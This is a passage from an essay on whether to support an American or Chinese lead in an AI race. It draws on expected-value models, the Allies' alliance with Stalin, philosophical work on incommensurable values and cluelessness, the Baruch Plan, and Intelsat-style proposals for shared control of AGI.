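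Even a slight preference for an American win over a Chinese one justifies measures that make it more likely without adding to the danger. For example, chip controls would be worthwhile if they raised the American chance of winning from 70 to 90 percent and left the risk of losing control at 20 percent. Anthropic recommends such controls partly to avoid a "neck-and-neck race". But they might provoke China into taking risks, and their benefit would then have to be weighed against the added danger, as with racing.

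### Power at home and other countries

The example assumes that a seizure of power is equally likely whether or not the United States races, but racing could make one more likely. A government in a hurry might merge its AI companies, as in *AI 2027*, or deploy military AI before deciding whom it should obey. If the chance of a seizure were 20 percent either way, racing would be slightly better, with a value of 0.563 against 0.554. If racing raised that chance from 20 to 40 percent, the value of racing would fall to 0.475, while the value of not racing would stay at 0.554. This loss is much larger than in the earlier case, where the risk of a seizure was the same for both choices.

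The example also includes only two countries. A Kenyan or a Peruvian might see less difference between an American and a Chinese win than an American would, and so have less reason to accept the added danger of a race. If they value an American win at 0.6 and a Chinese win at 0.4, racing is worse. Other countries might also build powerful AI. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, though few were close to the American and Chinese leaders.

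The example also leaves out what happens after a win. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks advocates of racing what good it does to reach AGI a year or two early and then let rivals catch up. In that case the race would continue. ChinaTalk's *AI Race*, which argues that the United States has to compete, describes the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War as one with no finishing line. Germany passed five laws to expand its fleet between 1898 and 1912, and in 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that both countries then hurried to build more like it. If AI goes the same way, a temporary American win is worth less than 1, and the extra risk may have brought very little benefit.

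### The risk of war

The model's most serious omission is the risk of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways racing could increase it. Faster military AI would leave people less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear power that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and go to war expecting to win.

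Racing could also give a country a reason to attack before its rival becomes too strong. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that a country would attack. Political leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

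China would strike first only if it noticed American progress in time and expected a superintelligence to leave it powerless. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises doubts about both conditions. Scepticism that today's language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States, so an American breakthrough could catch them off guard. Even good spies could more easily learn what American laboratories were building than predict what it would do. China is therefore less likely to attack deliberately, but if it does not see the danger, it also has less reason to negotiate.

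AI might also threaten nuclear deterrence by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, which countries rely on to retaliate after a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. He may be right, but Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

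Even a small added risk of war could change the answer. In the version of the example without a seizure of power, with a Chinese win worth 0.3, racing scores 0.651 and holding back scores 0.632. If racing added a 3 percent chance of a nuclear war as bad as losing control, that advantage would disappear. Holding back also carries a risk of war, because an American government that saw China pulling ahead might have the same motive to attack. The calculation therefore needs an estimate of how much racing would raise the risk of war, and nobody has a reliable one.

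## The Allies' choice to side with Stalin against Hitler

Someone who concludes from a calculation like niplav's that one winner would be less bad than another still has to decide how much help to give that side, and on what terms. Britain and the United States faced that decision in the Second World War, when they fought Hitler alongside Stalin, whose government had also killed millions of people.

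Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. That evening Winston Churchill promised on the BBC that "any man or state who fights against Nazism will have our aid", as The Spectator's *When Stalin was the lesser of two evils* recounts. In his 2010 book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that Churchill was right to side with Stalin, but that nothing could excuse some of what the Allies later agreed to.

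### What makes a compromise rotten

In his talk *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one that combines cruelty with humiliation. By humiliation he means treating people as if they were not human. Margalit argues that governments may accept shabby deals for the sake of peace but must refuse rotten ones "come what may". The victims usually have no part in the negotiations. At Munich in 1938, for example, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and the Czechoslovak representatives in the city could not present their case.

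In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, the lectures behind the book, Margalit (2006) called "come what may" an overstatement and allowed one exception, for a rotten compromise that prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. He also required that the people who suffer under a compromise have a prospect of relief within a generation, because nobody is entitled to sacrifice them for the sake of people not yet born. He thought the American Constitution stretched this limit by protecting the import of slaves until 1808, and even then it did not end slavery.

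### Why Hitler's regime ranked as worse

By June 1941, Hitler's regime had killed far fewer people than Stalin's. The philosopher John Gray, reviewing Margalit's book in The New York Review of Books, quotes Margalit's estimate that about six million people died under Stalin in the famine of 1932–33, which the government's policies caused, and 700,000 in the purge of 1937–38. Margalit therefore denies that Stalin was the lesser evil by ordinary standards of decency.

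He ranks Hitler's regime as worse because he thinks its evil was of a different kind. In his view, morality rests on the idea that all people share a common humanity. The Nazis rejected that idea by dividing people into permanent races, some of which did not count at all. Stalin's ideology still promised a classless society for everybody, even though Stalin brutalized the people who were supposed to live in it.

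Critics doubt that this difference matters so much. David Runciman, who teaches politics at Cambridge, objects in The National's *Let's not make a deal* that relying on it rewards good intentions, which the nastiest rulers can always claim. A reviewer in Commonweal asks whether killing an innocent Jew on the grounds that Jews do not count is really so much worse than killing an innocent bourgeois on the grounds that he stands in the way of the revolution. Gray argues that Lenin, who founded the Soviet state, had also denied moral standing to whole groups, including priests and richer peasants. He concludes that Churchill had to choose between two radical evils and chose correctly.

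The Allies could justify siding with Stalin by the danger Germany posed, without deciding which regime was morally worse. Germany was already at war with Britain and held most of Europe, and a Soviet defeat would have left it without a serious opponent on the continent. Hitler was also much harder to deal with than Stalin. In a January 1939 survey that Runciman cites, Americans were asked about a war between the two countries and preferred a Soviet victory to a German one by 83 percent to 17. He takes this as a judgement about danger, not morals.

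Counting past deaths would also have been a bad way to predict future ones. By the end of 1942, according to Gray, the Nazis had killed about 1.7 million Jews in the Soviet Union and the Baltic states alone. Ranking two possible AI winners by their records has the same problem, because a government may behave very differently once it has the power to do what it wants.

### Yalta and the people sent back

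Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin met at Yalta in February 1945. Margalit condemns their agreement as rotten because it accepted Stalin's cruel and humiliating rule over Eastern Europe. Soviet troops already occupied Poland, so the Allies could do little to prevent that rule, but Margalit thinks they were wrong to legitimize it.

The agreement also led Britain and the United States to return Soviet citizens, by force if they refused to go. According to Gray, more than two million had been sent back by 1947. Some had collaborated with the Nazis, but most were Soviet soldiers whom the Germans had captured. A few had never been Soviet citizens. Margalit considers the forced returns a crime against humanity.

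Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, argued that the repatriations were necessary to bring home about 25,000 British and American prisoners in Soviet hands and to keep on good terms with Stalin. Margalit found no evidence that the Soviet government had threatened to hold the prisoners, or that a refusal would have ended the alliance. Another review in The New York Review of Books, of a history of the repatriations, makes Eden's case look even weaker. It reports that British ministers settled the policy before Moscow had asked for anyone, and that one of them, Lord Selborne, foresaw that it would require force.

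In Austria in 1945, British troops used force and trickery to hand over 41,000 Cossacks, with their families, to the Red Army. The Spectator's *The unexpected cruelty of the British* describes a book by Carol Mather, who defends forcible repatriation as the lesser evil if peace and order were to return. But the Americans used a less cruel method at a camp near Munich. When George Orwell visited that May, he found them asking Russian prisoners whether they wanted to go back, according to The Spectator (1978). British officials wanted to keep their own operations secret because they would almost certainly have been unable to defend them in court. Eden never showed that every alternative to forcible repatriation was worse, as the lesser-evil defence requires.

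It is harder to explain why the alliance itself was not rotten. Commonweal's reviewer points out that even negotiating with a regime can help maintain it by making it respectable, and the Allies also gave Stalin weapons. One answer is the exception in Margalit's lectures, since the alliance helped prevent a Nazi victory while the repatriations prevented nothing comparable. This leaves governments to judge what counts as "much worse", and the philosopher Fabian Wendt argues that neither Margalit's account nor its main rivals are convincing about the limits of compromise.

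### What the helper answers for

Someone who makes the right choice between two evils has still helped to do something bad. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder, a phrase from Bernard Williams. Luban (2022), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, measures it with four questions that he takes from Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin:

- How bad is the wrong?
- Did the helper act freely and knowingly?
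- How much did the help contribute, and can the helper reverse it?
- How far does the helper share the wrongdoer's purpose?

Although Churchill knew what Stalin's government was like and did not share its aims, he helped it for the single purpose of defeating Nazism. That counts in his favour, but it did not limit what the aid would do. The Soviet army drove the Germans out of Poland and stayed there, and Churchill could not undo that by ending his aid. In May 1945 he asked his military chiefs whether British and American forces could push the Soviet army back and get Poland a fair deal, and the planners replied that it was not feasible.

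The Allies bear much more blame for the repatriations than for the alliance itself, because British soldiers themselves loaded the Cossacks onto the transports, rather than only strengthening someone who might mistreat them.

Regret matters because a helper who remembers the victims has a reason to stop helping once the purpose is achieved, and to protect whoever can still be protected. Churchill's broadcast shows how hard it is to keep remembering them. He said he would "unsay no word" of his attacks on communism, but then said that the past, with all its crimes, "flashes away".

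### Arendt's warning

Hannah Arendt, a philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, thought this kind of forgetting was normal. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, reprinted by The Montreal Review, she wrote that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". She meant officials who stayed in their posts under Hitler and later claimed they had prevented something worse. The government had introduced its measures against the Jews gradually, and at each stage people cooperated on the grounds that refusing would make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible. She argued that only people who withdrew from public life altogether could avoid being implicated.

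Luban tests her warning on two lawyers who stayed. Helmuth James von Moltke worked for the German armed forces and pressed them to obey international law. Bernhard Lösener helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which took away the rights of German Jews, but fought for clauses that made the laws cover fewer people. Luban concludes that both men saved lives by staying, would have saved none by leaving, and kept their moral judgement. Lösener is still a disturbing example, because he had joined the Nazi Party out of conviction and wrote persecution into law. Luban thinks the good he did does not cancel this.

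These two men show that people can resist corruption, but not how often they do, and Luban himself calls them unrepresentative. He thinks resisting requires constant opposition and enough allies to make that opposition effective. He agrees with Arendt that when these are missing, it is time to leave. He also describes a trap that James Thomson, who resigned from the American government over Vietnam, saw among his colleagues. They kept quiet to preserve their influence for a more important fight, then stayed quiet when it came.

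Arendt's advice works best when many people follow it together, because a government cannot function if all its officials stay at home. But if Britain had refused to help Stalin in 1941, neither dictatorship would have collapsed. Britain would have avoided complicity in Stalin's crimes at the expense of the people Germany went on to kill, since Germany would have had a better chance of winning in the east.

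### Where the comparison with AI fails

Neither the American nor the Chinese government today is equivalent to Hitler's or Stalin's. Margalit himself dislikes such analogies, and tells of a man who beats a whistling kettle because he hates steam locomotives and believes in killing them while they are young. Eden made that kind of mistake in 1956, when he treated the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser as another Mussolini. Commonweal's reviewer also doubts that anyone can learn how to deal with China from a war as extreme as the one against Hitler. The Allies' choice and the AI race share only the problem of helping a power one distrusts because another seems worse.

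Even that problem is different with AI. Churchill made his offer after the war had begun, so it could not have started the war. Backing one country in an AI race may help create the race, and the two governments could still agree to share or limit the technology. It was also obvious in 1941 which dictator was attacking Britain, whereas people choosing between AI winners have to rank them using uncertain forecasts. How to act on such an uncertain ranking is a separate problem.

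The alliance also had a natural end when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Western Allies kept armies and economies strong enough to contain the Soviet Union afterwards. An AI race may have no natural end. If it does end, a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore everyone who had helped it. Supporters of a country in the AI race therefore need to be more careful than Churchill was about what they hand over.

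### Support that can be withdrawn

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer within minutes. If it hands over a copy, it may have only a contract to restrain the customer, as Anthropic did with the American military. Chips fall in between, because a supplier can stop selling them, but those already delivered will keep working for years.

Allied countries can make their support conditional as long as the leading country needs something from them. The Netherlands and Taiwan would lose their leverage over chips if AI helped the United States do without their exports, so they would be wise to ask for guarantees early.

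Help can also have a narrow purpose. Engineers who use a powerful model to repair the software of hospitals and power stations make a country safer without giving its government much new power over anyone. Giving that government the model itself also gives it the means to attack. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead can support the repairs and object to handing over the model.

Other kinds of support are nearly irreversible, such as merging the leading AI companies under one authority, training military AI to obey one person, or giving a small group sole use of a system that improves itself. Conditions on such support have to be in force before it is given, because promises are unreliable once nobody can enforce them. At Yalta, Stalin promised free elections in Poland, but his army was already there, and the Polish communists rigged the vote in 1947.

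A government might ask for such powers only until the danger from its rival had passed. Under Margalit's time limit, people should refuse if the powers could be used cruelly and had no end date. A lock-in fails this test by definition. His exception might still permit a lock-in if the only alternative were much worse, such as human extinction, so it is important to check any claim that there is no alternative. Eden's colleagues accepted his claim that there was none, but Margalit could find no evidence for it.

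Small countries may have little choice about whom they support. When asked about deals with inhuman regimes that have nuclear weapons, Margalit answered that such deals might be acceptable if the regime's threats left no better option. By the same reasoning, a poor country that gave in to a dominant AI power's demands would bear less blame than a rich ally that volunteered its support.

The engineers who build these systems usually do have a choice, and many say they joined an AI company to make a dangerous race less dangerous. They can resign, but they cannot take their work with them. If they decided in advance what would make them leave, and told their colleagues, they would have some protection against the forgetting that Arendt described. That protection would be incomplete because people can remove limits they set for themselves, as Anthropic did with its pledge on safeguards.

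## When two outcomes cannot be ranked

Churchill had a ranking to act on, but some people doubt that forecasts about AI can support any ranking of an American and a Chinese win. One writer argued this in a June 2025 Effective Altruism Forum essay that links to Tomás B.'s question about American and Chinese AI. The writer judges actions by their effects on everyone who will ever live. By that standard, helping the United States win might be neither better nor worse than doing nothing, nor exactly as good.

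### Why intuition may not settle it

People can trust their intuition in daily life because they understand roughly how the things around them work and their past judgements have mostly turned out well. Someone who bites into a sandwich, for example, can be confident that it won't kill them. Neither reason applies to a world with superintelligence, which nobody has seen. The writer thinks that if AI speeds up other technology enough, people today may understand the next ten years no better than people in 1900 understood the next century.

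Judgements about the distant future have also often reversed. A medieval Christian who wanted to help later generations might have tried to spread the faith by force and never thought of promoting science. In the AI race, many people who worried about AI came to favour a single government-run American project in 2024, to keep ahead of China. But if China is unlikely to have enough chips to win, the main effect of such a project might be to make a coup easier.

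These cases are a good reason to be humble, but the writer chose them because they involve judgements that were later reversed. Other judgements have lasted, such as the view that eradicating smallpox would benefit later generations.

The writer concludes that the expected value of such an action is a range rather than a single number. The evidence does not pick out any one figure, so choosing one would be arbitrary, and more thought would not reveal a true figure within the range. If the range runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the action is better than a guaranteed 0.2 and worse than a guaranteed 0.8, but nobody can rank it against a guaranteed 0.5.

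### The small-improvement test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were exactly equal, a little more pay would make the legal career better, yet even with the extra pay it would not be clearly better than the musical one.

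The philosopher Ruth Chang has made heavy use of this test, which can distinguish indifference from ambivalence about who wins the AI race. If Tomás B. would be just as undecided after one country slightly strengthened its guarantee for foreigners, he had not judged the two outcomes equal.

Uncertainty about which outcome is better does not produce this result on its own. If two sealed boxes contain unknown amounts of money, and nothing suggests that either contains more, adding a dollar to one makes it the box to choose, even though it may well contain less. The careers differ from the boxes because the reasons for each career are of different kinds, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

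Values that are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, can still be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what James Griffin called "trumping", where any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. Someone who thought political freedom trumped wealth would easily choose a poor democracy over a rich dictatorship.

Chang thinks options like Raz's careers can still be compared. In *Hard Choices* (2017) she argues that they are "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. Her reasoning can be adapted to AI. Imagine a Chinese-led future so cruel that almost anyone would rank it below an American-led one. A long series of tiny improvements could turn it into the future the party would probably build. It is hard to believe that any one of them would make the two futures impossible to compare. If none would, the American future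 and the realistic Chinese one must be comparable, even if neither is better.

This resembles the puzzle of a heap of sand, which seems to remain a heap however many grains someone removes one at a time. The comparison may likewise fade gradually, with no single step that ends it. "Better" might also be a vague word, like "heap". Chang accepts that the small-improvement test alone does not rule out vagueness, and she argues against vagueness separately. Tomás B. can use the test without resolving this dispute, because on all these accounts he had not judged the outcomes equal.

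### When the consequences are unclear

The careers are hard to compare even for someone who knows exactly what each would be like. With AI, the consequences are also unknown. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a priest who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that most worries about unforeseeable effects are harmless. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her on the pavement. As far as anyone can tell, the two possibilities are equally likely, so they cancel out. She calls this simple cluelessness.

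Complex cluelessness is more serious. According to Greaves, it arises when three things are true:

- There are reasons to think one action would have much better long-run effects.
- There are other reasons to think the alternative would.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is giving money for mosquito nets, which save children from malaria but also affect population size, for better or worse. The choice of an AI winner seems to fit the description too. American voters can replace their leaders, but the United States has used force abroad far more often than China. Beijing might be quicker to stop an AI that openly defied it, but less likely to hear about the problem. These considerations are too different to cancel out the way the old lady's possible dictators do.

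Greaves doubts that being unable to rank two outcomes is always a deep problem. People face it when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and governments face it when they decide whether to go to war. Most people accept some arbitrariness in such choices without much distress, and she suggests that being paralysed by it might be a kind of illness. This is sensible advice about jobs, which people can leave, but it is less comforting about a decision that could lock in one government's power for good, even though distress doesn't help with that decision either.

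### Three ways to value the outcomes

An invented example shows when uncertainty prevents a ranking and when it doesn't. Suppose a careful person finds three valuations of the outcomes defensible and has no good reason to choose one. Each valuation uses a scale on which 0 is human extinction and 1 is an excellent future.

| Valuation | American win | Chinese win | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful: most checks on power survive | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
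| Bleak: either winner badly abuses its power | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| China-leaning: a few Americans seize power and rule worse than the party would | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

On the hopeful valuation, an American win is worth 0.9 and a Chinese win 0.6. On the bleak one, they are worth 0.2 and 0.1. The range of values for an American win overlaps a great deal with the range for a Chinese win, but if we consider only these two valuations, the American win ranks higher because it is worth more on each. In the same way, someone can be unsure how warm a house is and still know that it is warmer upstairs. So being very unsure how good either future would be is not, by itself, a reason to give up on ranking them.

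The outcomes cannot be ranked because the China-leaning valuation puts the Chinese win higher. If an American win became 0.05 better on every valuation, perhaps because foreigners gained some legal protection, the differences would be +0.35, +0.15 and −0.05. The last is still negative, so the improvement would not settle the choice, as it would have if the person had thought the outcomes equal. The outcomes could be ranked if new evidence raised the China-leaning figure for an American win from 0.2 to above 0.3, or if there were a good reason to reject that valuation.

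This example represents disagreement among estimates, which may not be the same as parity. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that a range of values cannot represent options that are on a par.

Whether two outcomes can be ranked depends largely on which valuations count as defensible. If every imaginable valuation did, nobody could rank anything, since somebody can always imagine a story in which the worst government leads to the best future. Mogensen admits that there is no good theory of how widely a reasonable person's probabilities should spread, and that his own argument relies largely on intuition. Critics of an American lead therefore have to show that a valuation favoring China fits the evidence about as well as the others do, not just that it is possible.

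### Rules for choosing without a ranking

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Three of them favour the American win in this example, and one permits either:

- **Equal weighting** averages the valuations. The American win scores (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.43, and the Chinese win scores (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.33.
- **Best worst case** compares the lowest figure for each outcome, which is 0.2 for the American win and 0.1 for the Chinese.
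- **Least regret** compares how much each choice could lose by not being the other. Choosing the American win loses at most 0.1 (0.3 − 0.2), and choosing the Chinese win loses at most 0.3 (0.9 − 0.6).
- **Maximality** forbids an option only if every valuation ranks some alternative higher. Neither win fails that test, so either choice is permissible.

The agreement among equal weighting, best worst case and least regret depends on these particular numbers. If the China-leaning valuation of an American win were 0.05 instead of 0.2, China would rank higher under the best-worst-case rule, but America would still rank higher under the other two.

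Equal weighting also makes the answer depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose a critic splits the China-leaning valuation into five versions with different stories but the same numbers. The seven valuations now average 0.30 for the American win and 0.31 for the Chinese, although only the counting has changed. Greaves gives a simpler case, in which someone is about to take a book from a shelf. The chance that it is red seems to be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much smaller if they are a list of colours. She thinks equal weighting is reasonable where the possibilities are symmetrical, as with a coin, but no sound principle makes two claims equally likely just because the arguments about them are inconclusive.

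The best-worst-case rule avoids counting but is extremely pessimistic. Mogensen argues that a rational person may be that pessimistic but surely need not be. The rule also leaves out most of the information, including the hopeful valuation's large gap of 0.3. The least-regret rule uses that gap, but one extreme valuation could decide the result.

Maximality ranks neither option above the other when the valuations disagree about which is better. Mogensen thinks it is too plausible to rule out, but he concedes that it has a drawback. Suppose someone who is very unsure whether a claim is true can take two bets. One pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, yet maximality can permit refusing each in turn.

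A government could make a similar mistake with AI. Suppose it supports an American win with legal protection for foreigners, then switches to supporting a Chinese win, then switches back to an American win without the protection. Maximality permits each switch, but the government ends up backing an outcome that is 0.05 worse on every valuation than the one it started with. The forum writer reasonably answers that somebody who can see the whole sequence may refuse the last switch, since maximality never required it. People who can't rank the outcomes should therefore be careful about changing sides.

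Greaves also considers stricter rules. One permits an option only if nothing else ranks higher on any valuation, which would forbid choosing either country's win and leave no permissible choice. Another leaves it indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. She thinks this second rule comes closest to explaining why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, but it gives no more help in making them.

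### Whether weak evidence can decide

The most common objection is that weak evidence is still evidence. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) describes the straightforward response to cluelessness as "run the numbers" on the long-run effects and pick whatever comes out best. The estimates may be fragile, in that a new argument could easily change them, but they can still favour one side. Someone who thinks an American win is 51 percent likely to be the better outcome, with equal stakes either way, has a reason to prefer it.

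The track record of experienced forecasters lends this some support. They do much better than chance on complicated political questions, such as when a war will end, without tracing every possible cause. The forum writer replies that wars depend on fairly familiar human behaviour, whereas the long-run effects of superintelligence do not. The best forecasters' estimates of the danger from AI also differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

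The writer also questions whether intuitions about such distant effects are even slightly better than chance. For example, an American may feel that an American win would be better partly out of patriotism, and nobody knows exactly how much to discount that feeling. It is still some evidence, but a little evidence for one side does not necessarily settle the comparison when it is unclear how to weigh the other considerations.

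Both sides are partly right, because evidence about an AI winner varies in quality. How a government would treat its critics in the first few years is close to an ordinary political question, and both countries' records help answer it. Those records are much weaker evidence of what its successors would do with digital minds in a thousand years. Someone who cares mostly about the next few decades can therefore probably reject more valuations, and has a better chance of ranking the outcomes. Lock-in would make the political evidence more relevant to the long run, because conduct in the first few years would shape the distant future. It is hard to say how much more relevant, since nobody has seen a lock-in of this kind.

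The writer's position has some very odd results. One reader asked whether it was really impossible to say which would do more for the total welfare of all beings, torturing his own family and friends or giving $100 to a shrimp charity. The writer said it was, and added that conscience still forbids the torture. Many people will conclude that the standard for ranking is too strict. The reader thought that the effects of most actions fade with time, so the near-term harm determines which is worse. That seems right about most ordinary actions, but the effects of choosing an AI winner are among the least likely to fade.

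### Choices that still have to be made

A government has to approve or refuse a chip export even if it cannot rank the outcomes. Its choice does not prove that it has ranked them, though critics say that it acts as if it had and might as well admit it. The person in Raz's example has to choose a career, and may become a lawyer without believing that law is better than music.

Chang's more positive answer, which the University of Oxford applies to hard medical treatment decisions, is that when other reasons run out, people can still deliberate and commit themselves to caring more about some of the values at stake. Somebody could commit to political freedom in this way and so support an American lead. This is a good account of how to choose a career, but it has limits when the choice would bind everyone else. A Peruvian who cares more about not being invaded has no reason to accept an American's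 commitment to freedom. People may also fall back on ordinary duties that do not depend on forecasts about the distant future, such as keeping promises and not helping anyone commit atrocities.

Another worry is that officials could use "I can't rank them" as an excuse for doing nothing, since they can always find one more consideration on each side of an unpleasant decision. But doing nothing is also a choice with unknown long-run effects, so cluelessness is no reason to prefer it. An official who refuses to act because the effects are unclear is assuming, without argument, that inaction is the safe option.

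Even someone who can't rank the two winners can rank many actions. In the example, an American win with better protection for foreigners is better than one without it on every valuation, and the same would be true of a Chinese win. A measure that only made an American win more likely would be better on some valuations and worse on others, so maximality would permit it but not require it. Racing differs from such a measure because it also raises the danger of losing control. In the earlier expected-value example, racing made sense only if a Chinese win was worth less than about 41 percent of an American one. It is worth 67, 50 and 150 percent on the hopeful, bleak and China-leaning valuations, so racing in that example is the worse choice on all three.

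Under all three valuations, a win by either country is also better than human extinction. Research that made extinction less likely without changing the countries' relative chances of winning would therefore be worthwhile under all three.

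## Shared control instead of a winner

Someone who distrusts both possible winners may ask why either country has to win. From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. It had to decide whether to exploit that advantage, keep it or give control of the weapons to an international body. Those four years are therefore the closest precedent for one country holding a decisive AI.

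### What the United States did with its monopoly

The United States has not used an atomic bomb in war since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It issued no nuclear ultimatum when communists backed by Moscow took over Eastern Europe. In June 1948 Stalin cut the roads and railways into West Berlin, and President Truman supplied the city by air for almost a year. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. In July 1948 he told advisers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women and children. In September he told his defence secretary that he would still use it if he had to.

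In 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, proposed that the United States and its allies form an international authority with a monopoly of atomic force and press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. He was fairly sure that Moscow would give in. His reasoning resembles the boldest case for an American AI lead, that the United States should use a temporary advantage to settle the world's affairs before its rival catches up.

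Truman's restraint is weaker evidence of good character than it looks, because he had little to threaten the Soviet Union with. The United States had 2 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Crews needed about two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them. A military committee reported in May 1949 that bombing 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

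Still, a government determined to dominate the world would probably have built bombs faster and kept a large army. The United States instead cut its forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years, largely because voters wanted the soldiers home. But the winner of an AI race might have a weapon that worked much better than those early bombs and did not need an occupying army, so its leaders would face a temptation that Truman never faced.

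Britain, America's closest ally, fared badly under the American nuclear monopoly. British scientists had helped build the bomb, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill in secret agreements that the two countries would keep sharing the work after the war. Most members of Congress did not know about these promises when they passed a law in August 1946 that ended almost all of this sharing. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An ally that helps the United States build a superintelligence would be wise to get its share written into a public treaty.

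### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, concluded that inspection alone would not prevent cheating, because the same plants could make fuel for power stations or for bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. If a government seized one, every other country would then have a clear warning.

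Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June. The authority's inspectors would have access to every country, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss how to enforce the ban, and the veto would stay. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

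The Soviet Union had understandable reasons to refuse. American allies would have had a majority on the authority, foreign inspectors would have travelled around a closed country, and the Americans would have kept their bombs during the transition and the knowledge of how to build them permanently. But the United States could hardly destroy its weapons first and trust Stalin to let inspectors in afterwards. Whichever side moved first would have been vulnerable until the other did its part. A fairer plan might have failed too, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and his spies had already obtained the American design.

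### Who would hold power under each proposal

Current proposals for sharing control of AI differ mainly in who could say no to the strongest member.

| Proposal | Who decides | What restrains the strongest member | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States on ordinary matters, with at least five other founders on major ones | Voting rules, kill switches and a divided model | May join later |
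| Coalition of democracies | Each government for itself | Allies' chips and chip-making machines | Outside until it meets the standards |
| Verified joint halt | Both governments | Inspection, and the rival's freedom to resume | Equal party |
| Two-power balance | Each government for itself | The rival's AI and nuclear weapons | Equal rival |

Intelsat, an international organisation, owned the first global communications satellite system. The United States could have built the system alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It brought in partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed other countries to build or permit the ground stations. The first agreements, in 1964, gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and prevented its share from ever falling below 50.5 percent.

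Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent of the vote from other members, which required at least some European support. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. When permanent agreements took effect in 1973, the United States accepted a cap of 40 percent on its share of the vote.

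Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban advanced training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

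With nine founders, the second condition requires six of them to agree. Four of America's partners could therefore block a major decision, and so could the United States alone, because the others have only 48 percent between them. The two-thirds vote is a less reliable check. Companies may buy some of the 23 percent of shares set aside for new members, but they get no vote. If they bought all those shares and the treaty counted only shares that carry a vote, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent. The United States could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and the founders' rule would be the only real restraint.

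Voting rights would do little to restrain the strongest member if it could seize the computers. Forethought therefore proposes putting half the data centres outside the United States, installing kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use, and dividing an encrypted model among the founding countries, with six needed to unlock it. These measures would make a seizure harder, but soldiers surrounding an American data centre might disable its switch before anyone used it. The model would also have to be unlocked whenever it was in use, which is when it would be most worth stealing.

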